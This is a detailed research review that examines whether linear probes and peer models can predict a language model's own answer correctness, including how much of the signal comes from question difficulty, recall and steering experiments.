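Probes on the activations predicted which problems students find hard better than which problems the model would fail. The gap widened as GPT-OSS reasoned for longer. At higher effort, the model solved more of the problems that students find hard, so human difficulty became a weaker predictor of its failures. The probe for the model's own success predicted those failures better than human difficulty did at every setting, so it captured more than how hard people find the problems.

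The length of the model's reasoning also suggests that difficulty for students differs from difficulty for the model. GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that students find hard, including many that it solved reliably, so a long chain of thought is a poor predictor of failure.

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes the model's success harder to read from its activations. The fall in the activation-based score from 0.58 to 0.40 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the baseline that used only words fell similarly, from 0.42 to 0.25. With five attempts per problem, the success rate can take only six values. As the model improves, more problems tie at five out of five, and any method has trouble ranking the rest.

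### Does longer reasoning weaken the signal?

The researchers also predicted whether the most common answer among five attempts was correct. The linear probe's AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three sets of problems, fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. A small neural network, which can pick up patterns that no single direction captures, scored 0.76 at high effort. The researchers suggest that the success signal remains when the model reasons at length, but in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

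The results for each set don't support such a general statement. The bottom row of the table averages MATH, GSM8K and AIME.

| Test set | Problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

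AIME, a harder competition, lowers the average. It has only 30 problems, and at high effort the model failed about two of them, so its AUROC depends on where the probe happened to rank those two. The apparent recovery also comes from AIME, where the neural network scored 0.858 and the linear probe 0.375. The neural network did worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K.

The AMC results are better evidence for a weakening signal, since the set has nearly 3,000 problems and AUROC fell at each step. On MATH, the largest set, AUROC didn't change. Longer reasoning seems to make the signal harder to detect on some problems but not others, and the study doesn't explain which.

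Even an imperfect forecast can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used one probe per model to route each problem to one of five model settings. For each setting they took the predicted chance of success p and the cost c, scaled from 0 to 1, and chose the one with the highest value of

p − λc

where λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.2, a cheap model has a 0.85 chance at a cost of 0.1, and an expensive one has a 0.92 chance at a cost of 1. The cheap model wins by 0.83 to 0.72. If its chance were only 0.3, it would score 0.28 and the problem would go to the expensive model. On MATH, the router roughly matched the 92 percent accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort for about 70 percent less. A router with perfect knowledge of which models would succeed could have reached 95.7 percent, so better forecasts would still help.

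### Two attempts at the same question

A probe that reads the activation at the end of a question can't distinguish between two attempts to answer it, because that activation is identical for both. At best, the probe can predict how often the model will succeed. It would need to read later activations to tell the attempts apart.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on artificial logic questions with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same layers four times. Kirin originally placed the probe just before the line with the final answer, but 56 percent of the readable answers had already stated the right conclusion by that point, so the probe may have been checking an answer instead of forecasting one. The revised test read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded any attempt that had already given an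 answer.

The AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. On a second set of 1,164 questions, those probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the activations. But question difficulty can't explain all of this signal, because when Kirin paired a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs. A language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, so much of this later signal could be read from the text itself.

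### Code, and stricter controls

Code is convenient for testing this because it can be graded automatically. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write programs for 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. About 40 percent of the programs passed their tests on the first attempt. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the prompt predicted which programs would pass with an AUROC of 0.881.

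Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco fitted a straight line between prompt length and each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation, then subtracted the part the line predicted. For example, if one number typically rises by 0.01 per token and a prompt is 200 tokens longer than average, the method subtracts 2 from that number. A new probe trained on the adjusted activations still reached 0.842.

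The signal therefore reflects more than prompt length, but length is a crude measure of difficulty. The tasks range from easy to hard, and a probe could do well by recognizing the kind of algorithm a task requires and inferring the difficulty level from that. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested other models on problems from the same source and found that a word-based baseline scored close to their probes. The baseline scored 0.86 to the probe's 0.91 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, and slightly outscored the probe, 0.83 to 0.81, for the model distilled from DeepSeek R1.

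Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used a stricter standard, counting only the probe's margin over the strongest of four prompt-based baselines. Many factual tests mix famous old facts with events after the model's training ended, so a probe can predict failure by detecting that a question mentions 2025. To address this, Kazei added obscure older facts that were probably in the training data, such as the winner of Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars.

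On these 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, a margin within the noise. On the obscure facts alone, it was 2.5 points less accurate than the best baseline. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points on samples from two public question sets, a far larger margin than Qwen's on the same sets. Llama's signal also transferred between the two sets, while the signals from Qwen and Google's Gemma 2 2B mostly did not.

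Model size doesn't seem to be the reason, since a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had nearly the same margin as the smaller one. Kazei points to training instead. Meta's training for Llama 3 included a stage that taught the model to decline questions it would confidently get wrong, and the reports on the other models describe nothing similar. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the models differ in many other ways. If it is right, developers can strengthen a correctness signal, perhaps without intending to.

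### Closed frontier models

The probes in this section all ran on open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to proprietary or future frontier systems. Kadavath and colleagues did run their P(IK) experiments on closed models, but that was in 2022, and they trained the whole model along with the output that made the predictions.

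The nearest evidence from a more recent closed model comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which traces the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes on individual prompts. The researchers found a circuit that by default leads the model to say it lacks the information to answer. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for "known entities" suppress that circuit and the model answers. When asked about the invented-sounding "Michael Batkin", the model declines.

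This signal reflects familiarity, which is different from predicting success. The researchers describe cases in which the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, so the features activate and the model makes up an answer. They studied a small number of prompts and did not measure how well the features predict correct answers across a large set.

A company can run probes on its own closed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) covers probes on Google's closed models, but for detecting misuse rather than wrong answers. Results from open models give mixed evidence about whether probes could predict success in frontier models. The direction found in Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, worked across the most pairs of question sets, which suggests that the signal becomes more general with size. But frontier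 models usually reason at length before they answer, and on the AMC problems longer reasoning made success harder to predict. Frontier models also rarely fail on many standard tests, so training a probe would require much harder questions to produce enough failures.

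## Is the signal about the model or about the question?

A probe that has learned that a model is weak in history can predict many of the model's failures using only information available to an outside observer. But it would give a low score to a question about Abraham Lincoln even if the model knew his life well.

There is also a reason to expect probes to rely on features of the question. Correctness, as Kazei notes, is a relation between an answer and the world, and a model can answer without representing it. But the model has to process the question's subject and wording, so those are always available to a probe.

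### Shortcuts in the question sets

Seo and colleagues examined the question sets that researchers commonly use to test predictions of factual errors, and found three main shortcuts.

Incomplete answer keys are one source of signal about the question. The ParaRel dataset lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that correctly answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. Many questions about a person's field have this problem. A probe can therefore learn to predict failure whenever it detects such a question, in which case it has learned a flaw in the marking.

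Another is the domain, or subject, as in the history example. Llama 3 8B's success rates on ParaRel tend towards 0 or 100 percent depending on the domain, so recognizing the domain accounts for much of a probe's accuracy.

The third is the type of question. A model that guesses will be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on a question that asks for a date or a name. On Mintaka, another set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B got 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions right and 40 percent of those that ask for a number.

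Seo and colleagues removed some of these shortcuts by hand, for example by dropping the yes-or-no questions. But they expect others remain undiscovered, so they also looked for a way to measure the combined effect of all the shortcuts.

### Subtracting the question's share

Their method uses sBERT, a model with 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a vector. Llama 3 8B is about 350 times larger. sBERT can register the topic and form of a question, but it is too small to store many facts, and its vectors contain nothing about what Llama knows. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict from these vectors whether Llama would answer correctly. They trained another network of the same design on Llama's own activations, and then subtracted:

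model's share = AUROC from Llama's activations − AUROC from sBERT's vectors

The second term is called the Approximate Question-side Effect. On ParaRel, Llama's activations scored 0.888 and sBERT's vectors scored 0.826, so only the difference of 0.062 is attributed to the model. Across six question sets, sBERT's vectors alone scored between 0.67 and 0.83. Earlier studies had cited scores above 0.80 on similar sets as evidence that models know what they know.

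Seo and colleagues then tested both predictors on ParaRel domains that were absent from their training. AUROC fell to 0.703 for the predictor using Llama's activations and to 0.576 for the one using sBERT's vectors, so the difference between them, the model's share, rose from 0.062 to 0.128. They conclude that predictors rely more on the model's own information once the shortcuts are gone.

A simpler explanation is that there was more room for improvement. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a baseline of 0.826 leaves 0.174 to gain. Llama's activations closed 35 percent of the gap between the baseline and 1 on familiar domains and 30 percent on new ones, so their share of the gap barely changed. On another set of questions, which call for an open-ended explanation of a person, book or event, the model's share fell from 0.153 on familiar domains to 0.067 on new ones.

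The two kinds of information probably also overlap a great deal, but the subtraction assumes that they simply add up. A question about an obscure actor looks hard to any reader, and the model fails to retrieve the answer because the actor is obscure. If the public signal alone gave an AUROC of 0.83, the private signal alone 0.80, and both together 0.89, the subtraction would leave only 0.06 for the model, because everything the two signals share is counted as public. The remainder therefore measures what the private signal adds to the public one, which may be much less than the private signal contains.

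sBERT's ignorance causes an error in the other direction. How famous a person is counts as public signal, since any well-read model can judge it, but sBERT has read too little to judge it well. The subtraction then credits Llama with information that another large model could have supplied. The errors pull in opposite directions and their sizes are unknown, so the remainder is only a rough estimate of the private signal.

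Seo and colleagues also tried a signal that could hardly contain the question's topic, because it is a single number, compared with the 4,096 in an activation. They told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On the new ParaRel domains, this average had an AUROC of 0.731, slightly above the probe's 0.703. This suggests that some of the signal that carries over to new domains comes from Llama's attempt to answer. However, another model's confidence on the same questions might have predicted Llama's success just as well.

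### Comparing cases of equal difficulty

Researchers can also control for difficulty by comparing only equally difficult cases, instead of subtracting its effect. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measures a task's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it. Within groups of equal difficulty, models' stated confidence still separated right attempts from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.74 over four models and nine benchmarks.

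That is a strong result, but it doesn't isolate private signal. The confidence refers to a particular attempt, which may contain mistakes that any reader could notice. The measure of difficulty is also coarse because, with three other models, it can take only four values, so tasks in the same group may still differ in difficulty.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tested whether features that summarize how a model's internal state develops as it reasons improve on a forecast based on difficulty alone. The researchers fixed their analysis before running the test and found no detectable improvement in AUROC on new problems. A later search between 128 and 2,048 tokens of reasoning found none either. They also reconstructed an earlier positive result, which fell to chance when they compared attempts at the same problem.

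By contrast, Kirin's probe distinguished correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. The studies may not conflict, because that probe read the hidden states directly, and summary features could miss what it detected. But Kirin's result comes from only 73 pairs, so the negative result deserves at least as much weight.

### Can another model predict as well?

The most direct test is to compare how well a model predicts its own results with how well another model, given the same training, predicts them. Xiao and colleagues did this with Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Each model wrote out its answers, and a separate model with access to the answer key marked them. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on about 10,000 of these marked answers to predict whether a named model's answer was correct. One version of the predictor saw only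 the question, and the other also saw the answer. The table gives the accuracy and then the AUROC of the predictions on about 3,500 other questions.

| Predictor | Model predicted | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 77.6% / 0.747 | 80.7% / 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 78.2% / 0.753 | 84.4% / 0.875 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | 82.8% / 0.732 | 84.4% / 0.784 |
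| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 72B | 83.1% / 0.763 | 84.6% / 0.838 |

Xiao and colleagues report that when the models saw only the question, Llama predicted whether its own answers would be correct with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted whether Llama's would be with 78.2 percent. Llama therefore had no advantage in predicting its own correctness.

These accuracies are weak evidence that either model learned to predict Llama's correctness. Llama answers 78.3 percent of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always expected it to be right would score about the same as either model. The AUROCs of 0.747 and 0.753 are better evidence because both are well above chance. Both models learned to rank questions by how likely Llama was to answer correctly, and did so about equally well.

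When the predictors could see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which it can check answers against. Qwen was also better at judging Llama's answers (AUROC 0.875) than its own (0.838). One likely reason is that a false belief that leads a model to a wrong answer will often lead it to approve that answer too.

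The question-only results do leave room for a small advantage. Qwen predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 0.031, while Llama had no such lead on its own results. Part of Qwen's lead could come from being a better predictor in general. To cancel out such differences, we can average the two self-predictions and subtract the average of the two cross-predictions:

(0.747 + 0.763)/2 − (0.753 + 0.732)/2 = 0.0125

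The same calculation gives 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models that Xiao and colleagues tested, and 0.013 for the pair that Kadavath and colleagues compared in 2022. All four differences are positive, as a weak private signal would produce, but they are no larger than ordinary variation between runs. Xiao and colleagues report two AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B predicting its own correctness from the question alone, 0.719 and 0.730.

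### One predictor for eight models

If most of the signal is about the question rather than the model, other models' records of right and wrong answers should help predict whether a given model will answer correctly. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training a single predictor, based on Qwen3 8B, on the records of eight models and comparing it with eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's record.

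The general predictor was better for all eight models. When the predictors saw the answers, its AUROC on MMLU was 0.041 higher on average. Qwen3 8B was one of the eight, and training it on the other models' records as well as its own raised its AUROC for predicting its own correctness from 0.835 to 0.867. When the predictors saw only the question, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.781 with the general predictor, up from 0.735.

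The general predictor had more data, since it was trained on eight records and each separate predictor on only one. When the researchers trained both the general predictor and the separate predictor for Llama 3.1 8B until each stopped improving, the gap between them narrowed from 0.033 to 0.018.

The predictor also worked on a model outside its training. For Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. In a version that showed only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847, while a predictor trained on the one model's record scored 0.810.

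Much of what predicts one model's correctness also predicts that of other models. Some of it is knowledge of the right answer, which helps to judge any model's work, and some is a sense of which questions are hard for models in general. Xiao and colleagues conclude further that models have little or no special information about their own correctness. That conclusion is less secure, because a weak signal specific to one model could go undetected in tests where models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions.

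### Self-probes and peer probes

Ashuach and colleagues designed their study to find such a hidden signal. They tested three open models of similar size (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on five question sets. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual recall. MATH and GSM1K contain mathematics problems, for which the models could write out their working.

A self-probe uses Llama's activations at the end of a question to predict whether Llama will answer it correctly. A peer probe makes the same prediction from Gemma's or Qwen's activations on the same question. Both train on Llama's record of right and wrong answers. Other probes use a dedicated embedding model with 8 billion parameters, which represents text far better than sBERT.

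If activations contained only public signal, the self-probe should predict no better than the best peer. Better predictions would suggest that the model's activations contain information about its chances of answering correctly that the other models' activations don't.

Self-probes had no reliable lead on the full question sets. In mathematics, peer probes and embedding probes matched them. On the factual sets, self-probes did slightly better than embedding probes, but Llama's and Qwen's were no better than the best peer probe. Gemma's had a consistent lead of about 0.02. However, Gemma's activations were also usually the best peer for predicting the other two models, so its lead could simply mean that Gemma represents questions better.

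### What agreement hides

Ashuach and colleagues point out that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics problems. This agreement makes a peer probe appear to contain more information about the target model than it does, so these results are weaker evidence that the signal is public than they seem.

If Llama and Gemma are either both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions, a perfect predictor of Gemma's correctness will also predict Llama's with 80 percent accuracy, even if it contains no information about Llama. It will be wrong about Llama only on the other 20 questions, where one model is right and the other is wrong.

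Gemma's activations might therefore contain a private signal about whether Gemma has retrieved an answer, and a probe could use that signal to predict whether Llama answers correctly. Llama's private signal would then give its self-probe little advantage over the peer probe on the full set, even if both models had such a signal.

To remove the stand-in, Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on the full set of questions but tested them only on questions where the two models disagreed. If they had also trained only on disagreements, a probe could have predicted Llama's failure by detecting Gemma's success, since one would always mean the other.

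### An advantage on facts but not in mathematics

On the factual disagreements, self-probes beat the best peer probe for all three models on all three sets. The differences were statistically significant for both linear probes and small neural networks. In mathematics, self-probes had no advantage even on the disagreements.

The researchers repeated the tests with Qwen3 32B added, both as a model to predict and as a peer. The table shows the self-probe's AUROC on disagreements minus the best peer's. Each cell gives the average over layers, then the value for the best layer.

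| Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.023 / 0.056 | 0.034 / 0.081 | 0.025 / 0.035 | −0.010 / 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 / 0.065 | 0.018 / 0.030 | 0.020 / 0.042 | −0.011 / −0.007 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.016 / 0.033 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.015 / 0.031 | −0.004 / 0.011 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 / 0.005 | 0.022 / 0.012 | 0.015 / 0.045 | −0.009 / 0.001 |

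With the larger peer included, several of the Mintaka differences were no longer statistically significant. On GSM1K, the peers were ahead at the best layer by 0.09 to 0.145 for the three smaller models. Those figures are unreliable because GSM1K has only about 1,000 problems, and the three smaller models disagreed on just 142 to 216 of them, depending on the pair. The other datasets had about 800 to 3,000 disagreements per pair.

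The factual advantage was around zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and was largest towards the end. Ashuach and colleagues therefore suggest that the private signal comes from each model's retrieval of its own memories, which builds up over the layers. This fits the idea that correctness probes mainly detect recall.

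For mathematics, the paper found no consistent advantage at any depth. It infers that a problem's structure determines its difficulty, and that any competent model can read that structure. Another reason may be that the probes read activations at the end of the question. Factual answers were limited to 32 tokens and depend largely on what the model has retrieved by then, whereas mathematical solutions could run to 2,048 tokens, and an error may come hundreds of tokens later. A private signal about the solution could still appear while the model is working through the problem.

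The researchers also tested how much of the signal comes from names and topics alone by reducing each question to its names and nouns. The Hungerford question would become something like "This text discusses Hungerford, city, and country." Probes on the activations for these fragments kept 54 to 75 percent of their above-chance performance on the factual sets, and 76 percent on MATH. On GSM1K they fell to chance, because words such as "savings account" don't indicate how hard the arithmetic is. The probes read the model's own activations, so part of what they detected in names could be how familiar the names were to that model.

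### How large is the private signal?

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5 percent. This is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that the self-probe covers:

share = (self − best peer) / (1 − best peer)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe beats the best peer by 0.034 averaged across layers, which is 6.8 percent of the distance from the peer's score to a perfect score. That distance is therefore 0.50, so the best peer scored about 0.50 and Gemma's self-probe about 0.53. The raw differences are a better guide than the shares to how much the signal would help. Over the twelve factual cells in the table, they average about 0.02 across layers and 0.04 at the best layer.

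The self-probes' scores on factual disagreements were also low. For the three smaller models at their best layers, the published figures imply scores between about 0.53 and 0.59. Gemma's self-probe reached about 0.78 on the full TriviaQA set but only about 0.56 on the disagreements. Ashuach and colleagues expected a drop, because models tend to disagree on questions at the edge of their knowledge, where success is hard to predict. Still, 0.56 is little better than guessing, and these are the questions where only information about the individual model can help.

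### Is the test unfair to the peer?

The disagreement test might exaggerate even this small signal. If Gemma's activations contain a private signal that Gemma has retrieved an answer, a probe trained on them to predict Llama's correctness will learn to use it, since the two models usually succeed on the same questions. When the models disagree, the signal is highest where Gemma is right and Llama is wrong, so it makes the peer probe less accurate than it would have been with public signal alone.

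If both models have equally strong private signals, Llama's raises the self-probe's performance above what the public signal alone would give, while Gemma's misleads the peer probe and lowers its performance below that level by a similar amount. About half of the measured gap would then come from Gemma's signal, so a gap of 0.04 would mean that Llama's private signal adds only about 0.02.

This handicap arises only if the peer has a private signal about itself. Public signal can't cause it, because the probe is trained on which questions Llama answers correctly. If Gemma is good at sports and Llama is not, the probe on Gemma's activations still learns to give sports questions a low score. So if the models represent public features about equally well, a gap on the disagreements means that at least one of them has a private signal, though the handicap makes the size of that signal uncertain.

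Ashuach and colleagues answer another objection, that the disagreements are harder and less typical than the questions the probes trained on. Such a shift might favor self-probes for reasons unrelated to private signal. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, yet the peer probes lost much more. But a shift need not affect both kinds equally, and the handicap would also produce a larger loss for peer probes.

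The mathematics results are a better answer. The researchers selected those disagreements in the same way, and MATH had more than 2,500 for each pair of the smaller models. The self-probes still gained no advantage, so selecting disagreements is not enough to create a gap. To measure the private signal without the handicap, researchers could train one probe on Gemma's activations and another on both Gemma's and Llama's, then compare how well they predict Llama's correctness on all questions. Any improvement would come from information in Llama's activations that the probe couldn't get from Gemma's.

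## Does the signal track truth, and does the model act on it?

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the small private signal on factual questions comes from the model retrieving its memories. If so, the signal may show only that the model has found something in memory, whether or not it is true. It would miss every error that the model recalls as easily as a fact.

### Association errors and guesses

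Language models link famous names to words that often appear near them in the training text. "Barack Obama" often appears with "Chicago", so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". If it completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", the error is different, because the model probably has no information about her and is just naming a plausible city. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that the Obama error, unlike the Johnston error, comes from the same internal process as a correct answer. Their example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is wrong, because he taught there and studied elsewhere.

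The researchers wrote 12,293 fill-in-the-blank prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete them. To sort the errors, they ran each prompt again while blocking later tokens from attending to the subject's name, such as "Barack Obama". They measured the change in next-word probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

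The cut-off was the average change for correct answers. Wrong answers above it are "associated hallucinations" (association errors), and those below it are "unassociated hallucinations", which are essentially guesses. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association errors and 7,381 guesses, and Mistral's counts were similar.

Cheang and colleagues then tested five ways of telling errors from correct answers. Three are probes that read the model's activations or attention. The other two use only the probability of the answer or the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. The table gives AUROCs from tests with 200 correct answers and 200 errors of one kind.

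| Detector | Llama, association errors | Llama, guesses | Mistral, association errors | Mistral, guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

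A detector can do well overall and still be poor at catching association errors, because its AUROC on a mixture of errors is the weighted average of its AUROCs on each kind. Association errors made up 16 percent of Llama's errors. A detector that scored 0.69 on them and 0.93 on guesses would therefore have an overall AUROC of

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89

The mixture also depends on how famous the subjects are. Guesses fell from 94 percent of Llama's answers for the subjects with the fewest page views to 34 percent for those with the most, while association errors rose from 1 percent to 14 percent. A detector tested mostly on obscure names will therefore look better than it would be on the well-known people and places that users often ask about.

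### A signal of recall?

The researchers also tried to train Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. They first trained it to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had guessed and to keep its original answer on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. Llama then declined 82 percent of new questions on which it would have guessed, but only 28 percent of those that led to association errors. It declined 29.5 percent of the questions it had answered correctly, so the training did not help it separate association errors from correct answers. When the researchers instead trained it to refuse questions that led to association errors, it declined only 33 percent of new ones.

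These results make more sense if activations mainly reflect recall than if they mark true answers in some consistent way. If they did consistently mark true answers, 1,000 examples of each kind should have been enough for a probe or refusal training to learn the difference. Obama's name brings up a lot of stored information whether the model answers correctly or not, while Brenda Johnston's brings up very little. Recall would also explain why Mistral 7B's correctness direction gave the A. A. Milne question a high score even though the model got his birth year wrong.

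The sorting method partly guarantees this result. Cheang and colleagues counted an error as an association error if the subject's name affected it at least as much as it affects an average correct answer, so a detector based on attention to the name was bound to have trouble. They acknowledge this, and point out that disrupting the activations at the subject's name or at the last token also affected association errors and correct answers in similar ways. But these tests also measure how much the probabilities change, and a confident prediction can change more than one already spread over many words. The association errors may largely be Llama's confident errors, which answer probability can't be expected to catch.

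The sorting doesn't explain why a probe trained specifically to separate association errors from correct answers reached only 0.69. That score is above chance, so some information about correctness remains. Part of it could be public signal, since some kinds of question, such as those about birthplaces, may lead to association errors more often than others. For short factual completions by two small models, the evidence supports the claim in the paper's subtitle that internal states "mainly" reflect recall.

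### True and false statements

Much of the evidence that models represent truth comes from a different kind of experiment, in which a model reads statements written by others and a probe classifies them as true or false. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated a well-known 2023 experiment of this type by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and confirmed its main results. On topics left out of their training, probes reached 83 percent accuracy with the best layer of Llama 2 7B and 71 percent with the best layer of OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta.

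They doubt this test is hard enough. Many of the false statements were made by replacing a correct value with a random wrong one, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". Others were absurd, such as one about zebras flying. A probe could reject these because they are unlike anything the model would write, without detecting that they are false. On 245 sentences generated by OPT, accuracy was at most 64 percent, or 73 percent with a cut-off tuned for those sentences.

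Servedio and colleagues therefore propose testing the model on false statements to which it assigns a high probability, and on its own answers to questions. They conclude that probes still generalize poorly to model-generated text. This is the same weakness that Cheang and colleagues found, because the errors in generated text are ones to which the model assigned a high probability.

### Right answers that the model does not give

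Even if activations don't mark a wrong answer as false, they might contain the right answer alongside it. A monitor could then detect the error by comparing the two.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict its errors in addition. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums of three-digit numbers and read its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the first digit of the result. They trained one probe to predict the digit Gemma would write and another to predict the correct digit. For 268 + 341, the correct digit is 6, but a model that missed the carry would write 5. If the first probe gives 5 and the second gives 6, their disagreement predicts an error.

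Both probes reached about 90 percent accuracy or more in the last layers, although Gemma got half of the 800 sums wrong. Error detectors built from such probes were also over 90 percent accurate. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85 percent accurate on the addition steps in GSM8K word problems.

But the second probe might have been doing the addition itself, since the activations contain both numbers and a flexible probe could learn to add them. To check, the researchers trained probes at layer 5 to read the individual digits of the two numbers, and these probes were 88 to 100 percent accurate. But probes could predict the correct sum well only in much deeper layers. If a probe could compute the sum from the numbers alone, it should have succeeded at layer 5 too.

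This check rules out only the simplest version of the worry. A small probe trained on 560 sums may fail to learn addition from separate digits but still manage the last step once the model has mostly completed the calculation. Sun and colleagues think Gemma's activations more plausibly contain partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe refines, than a clean copy of the right answer.

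Gemma also made little use of warnings. When a detector flagged a step in a word problem, the researchers added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had Gemma redo the step. With the best messages, Gemma fixed 11.8 percent of the 178 real errors flagged, or about 21. It did not change any of the 22 correct steps that the detector flagged by mistake.

For facts, the strongest recent claim comes from Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 factual questions each. They then examined the cases where the first token of the correct answer was not the model's top choice. They counted that token as readable if it scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces for a question about a birthplace.

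Three methods were used to score the tokens. The simplest applies the model's final matrix to the output of a middle layer, as if the network ended there. Depending on the method and the model, the correct token was readable in 23 to 43 percent of failures. A control probe trained on randomly chosen "correct" answers reached 10 to 15 percent, close to the 11 percent expected from guessing among nine options. The methods often identified different failures as readable, and all three agreed on only 10 to 16 percent of them.

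Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final activation, raising the correct token's score to a level typical of the model's successes. This corrected the first token in 83 to 92 percent of failures, but the whole answer in only 30 to 38 percent. The edit can't show that the model already had the answer, because the researchers supplied it. The edit also worked slightly less well on readable failures than on unreadable ones where the model had been equally far from choosing the right token.

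A comparison of prompt formats is better evidence. For some questions, a model succeeded with one format and failed with another. Copying an activation from the successful run into the failed one, about three quarters of the way through the network, corrected the first token in 56 to 89 percent of cases. An activation from a different question corrected it in at most 12 percent. Each model had only 18 to 45 pairs of successful and failed runs, but the results show that a model can retrieve a fact under one wording and fail to produce it under another.

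These measurements are easy to get wrong. In an earlier version of Ruscio and Thompson's paper, the code applied a scaling step to the final activation twice. For one model, the scores computed from that activation matched the model's actual top choice in only 16 percent of checks. After fixing the error, they withdrew their claim that models fall into two groups that fail for different reasons.

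None of this contradicts the finding about recall, because "Honolulu" might be readable somewhere in the network even as the model writes "Chicago" with activations that look like ordinary recall. But it is hard to decide what a monitor should look for. When the model does addition, there are only ten possible digits, so a probe can pick the best one. For open factual questions, Ruscio and Thompson's methods check whether a known correct answer is readable, and a monitor that already had the correct answer wouldn't need to read the model's activations.

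### From reading a signal to changing it

A probe can show that information is decodable from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, a model may decline more questions when its correctness signal is low. The signal might cause the refusals, or obscure names in the questions might both lower the signal and separately trigger refusals.

To separate these explanations, researchers keep the question the same and change only the signal. They usually do this by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. Any large added vector can disrupt a model, so a good experiment compares the vector's effect with the effects of random vectors of the same size.

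In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this for name recognition. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of directions chosen from a large learned set. In two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they found some directions that were active almost only for players, films, cities and songs the model could recall facts about, and others that were active almost only for those it couldn't. The "unknown" direction responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the "known" direction responded to the real titles, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

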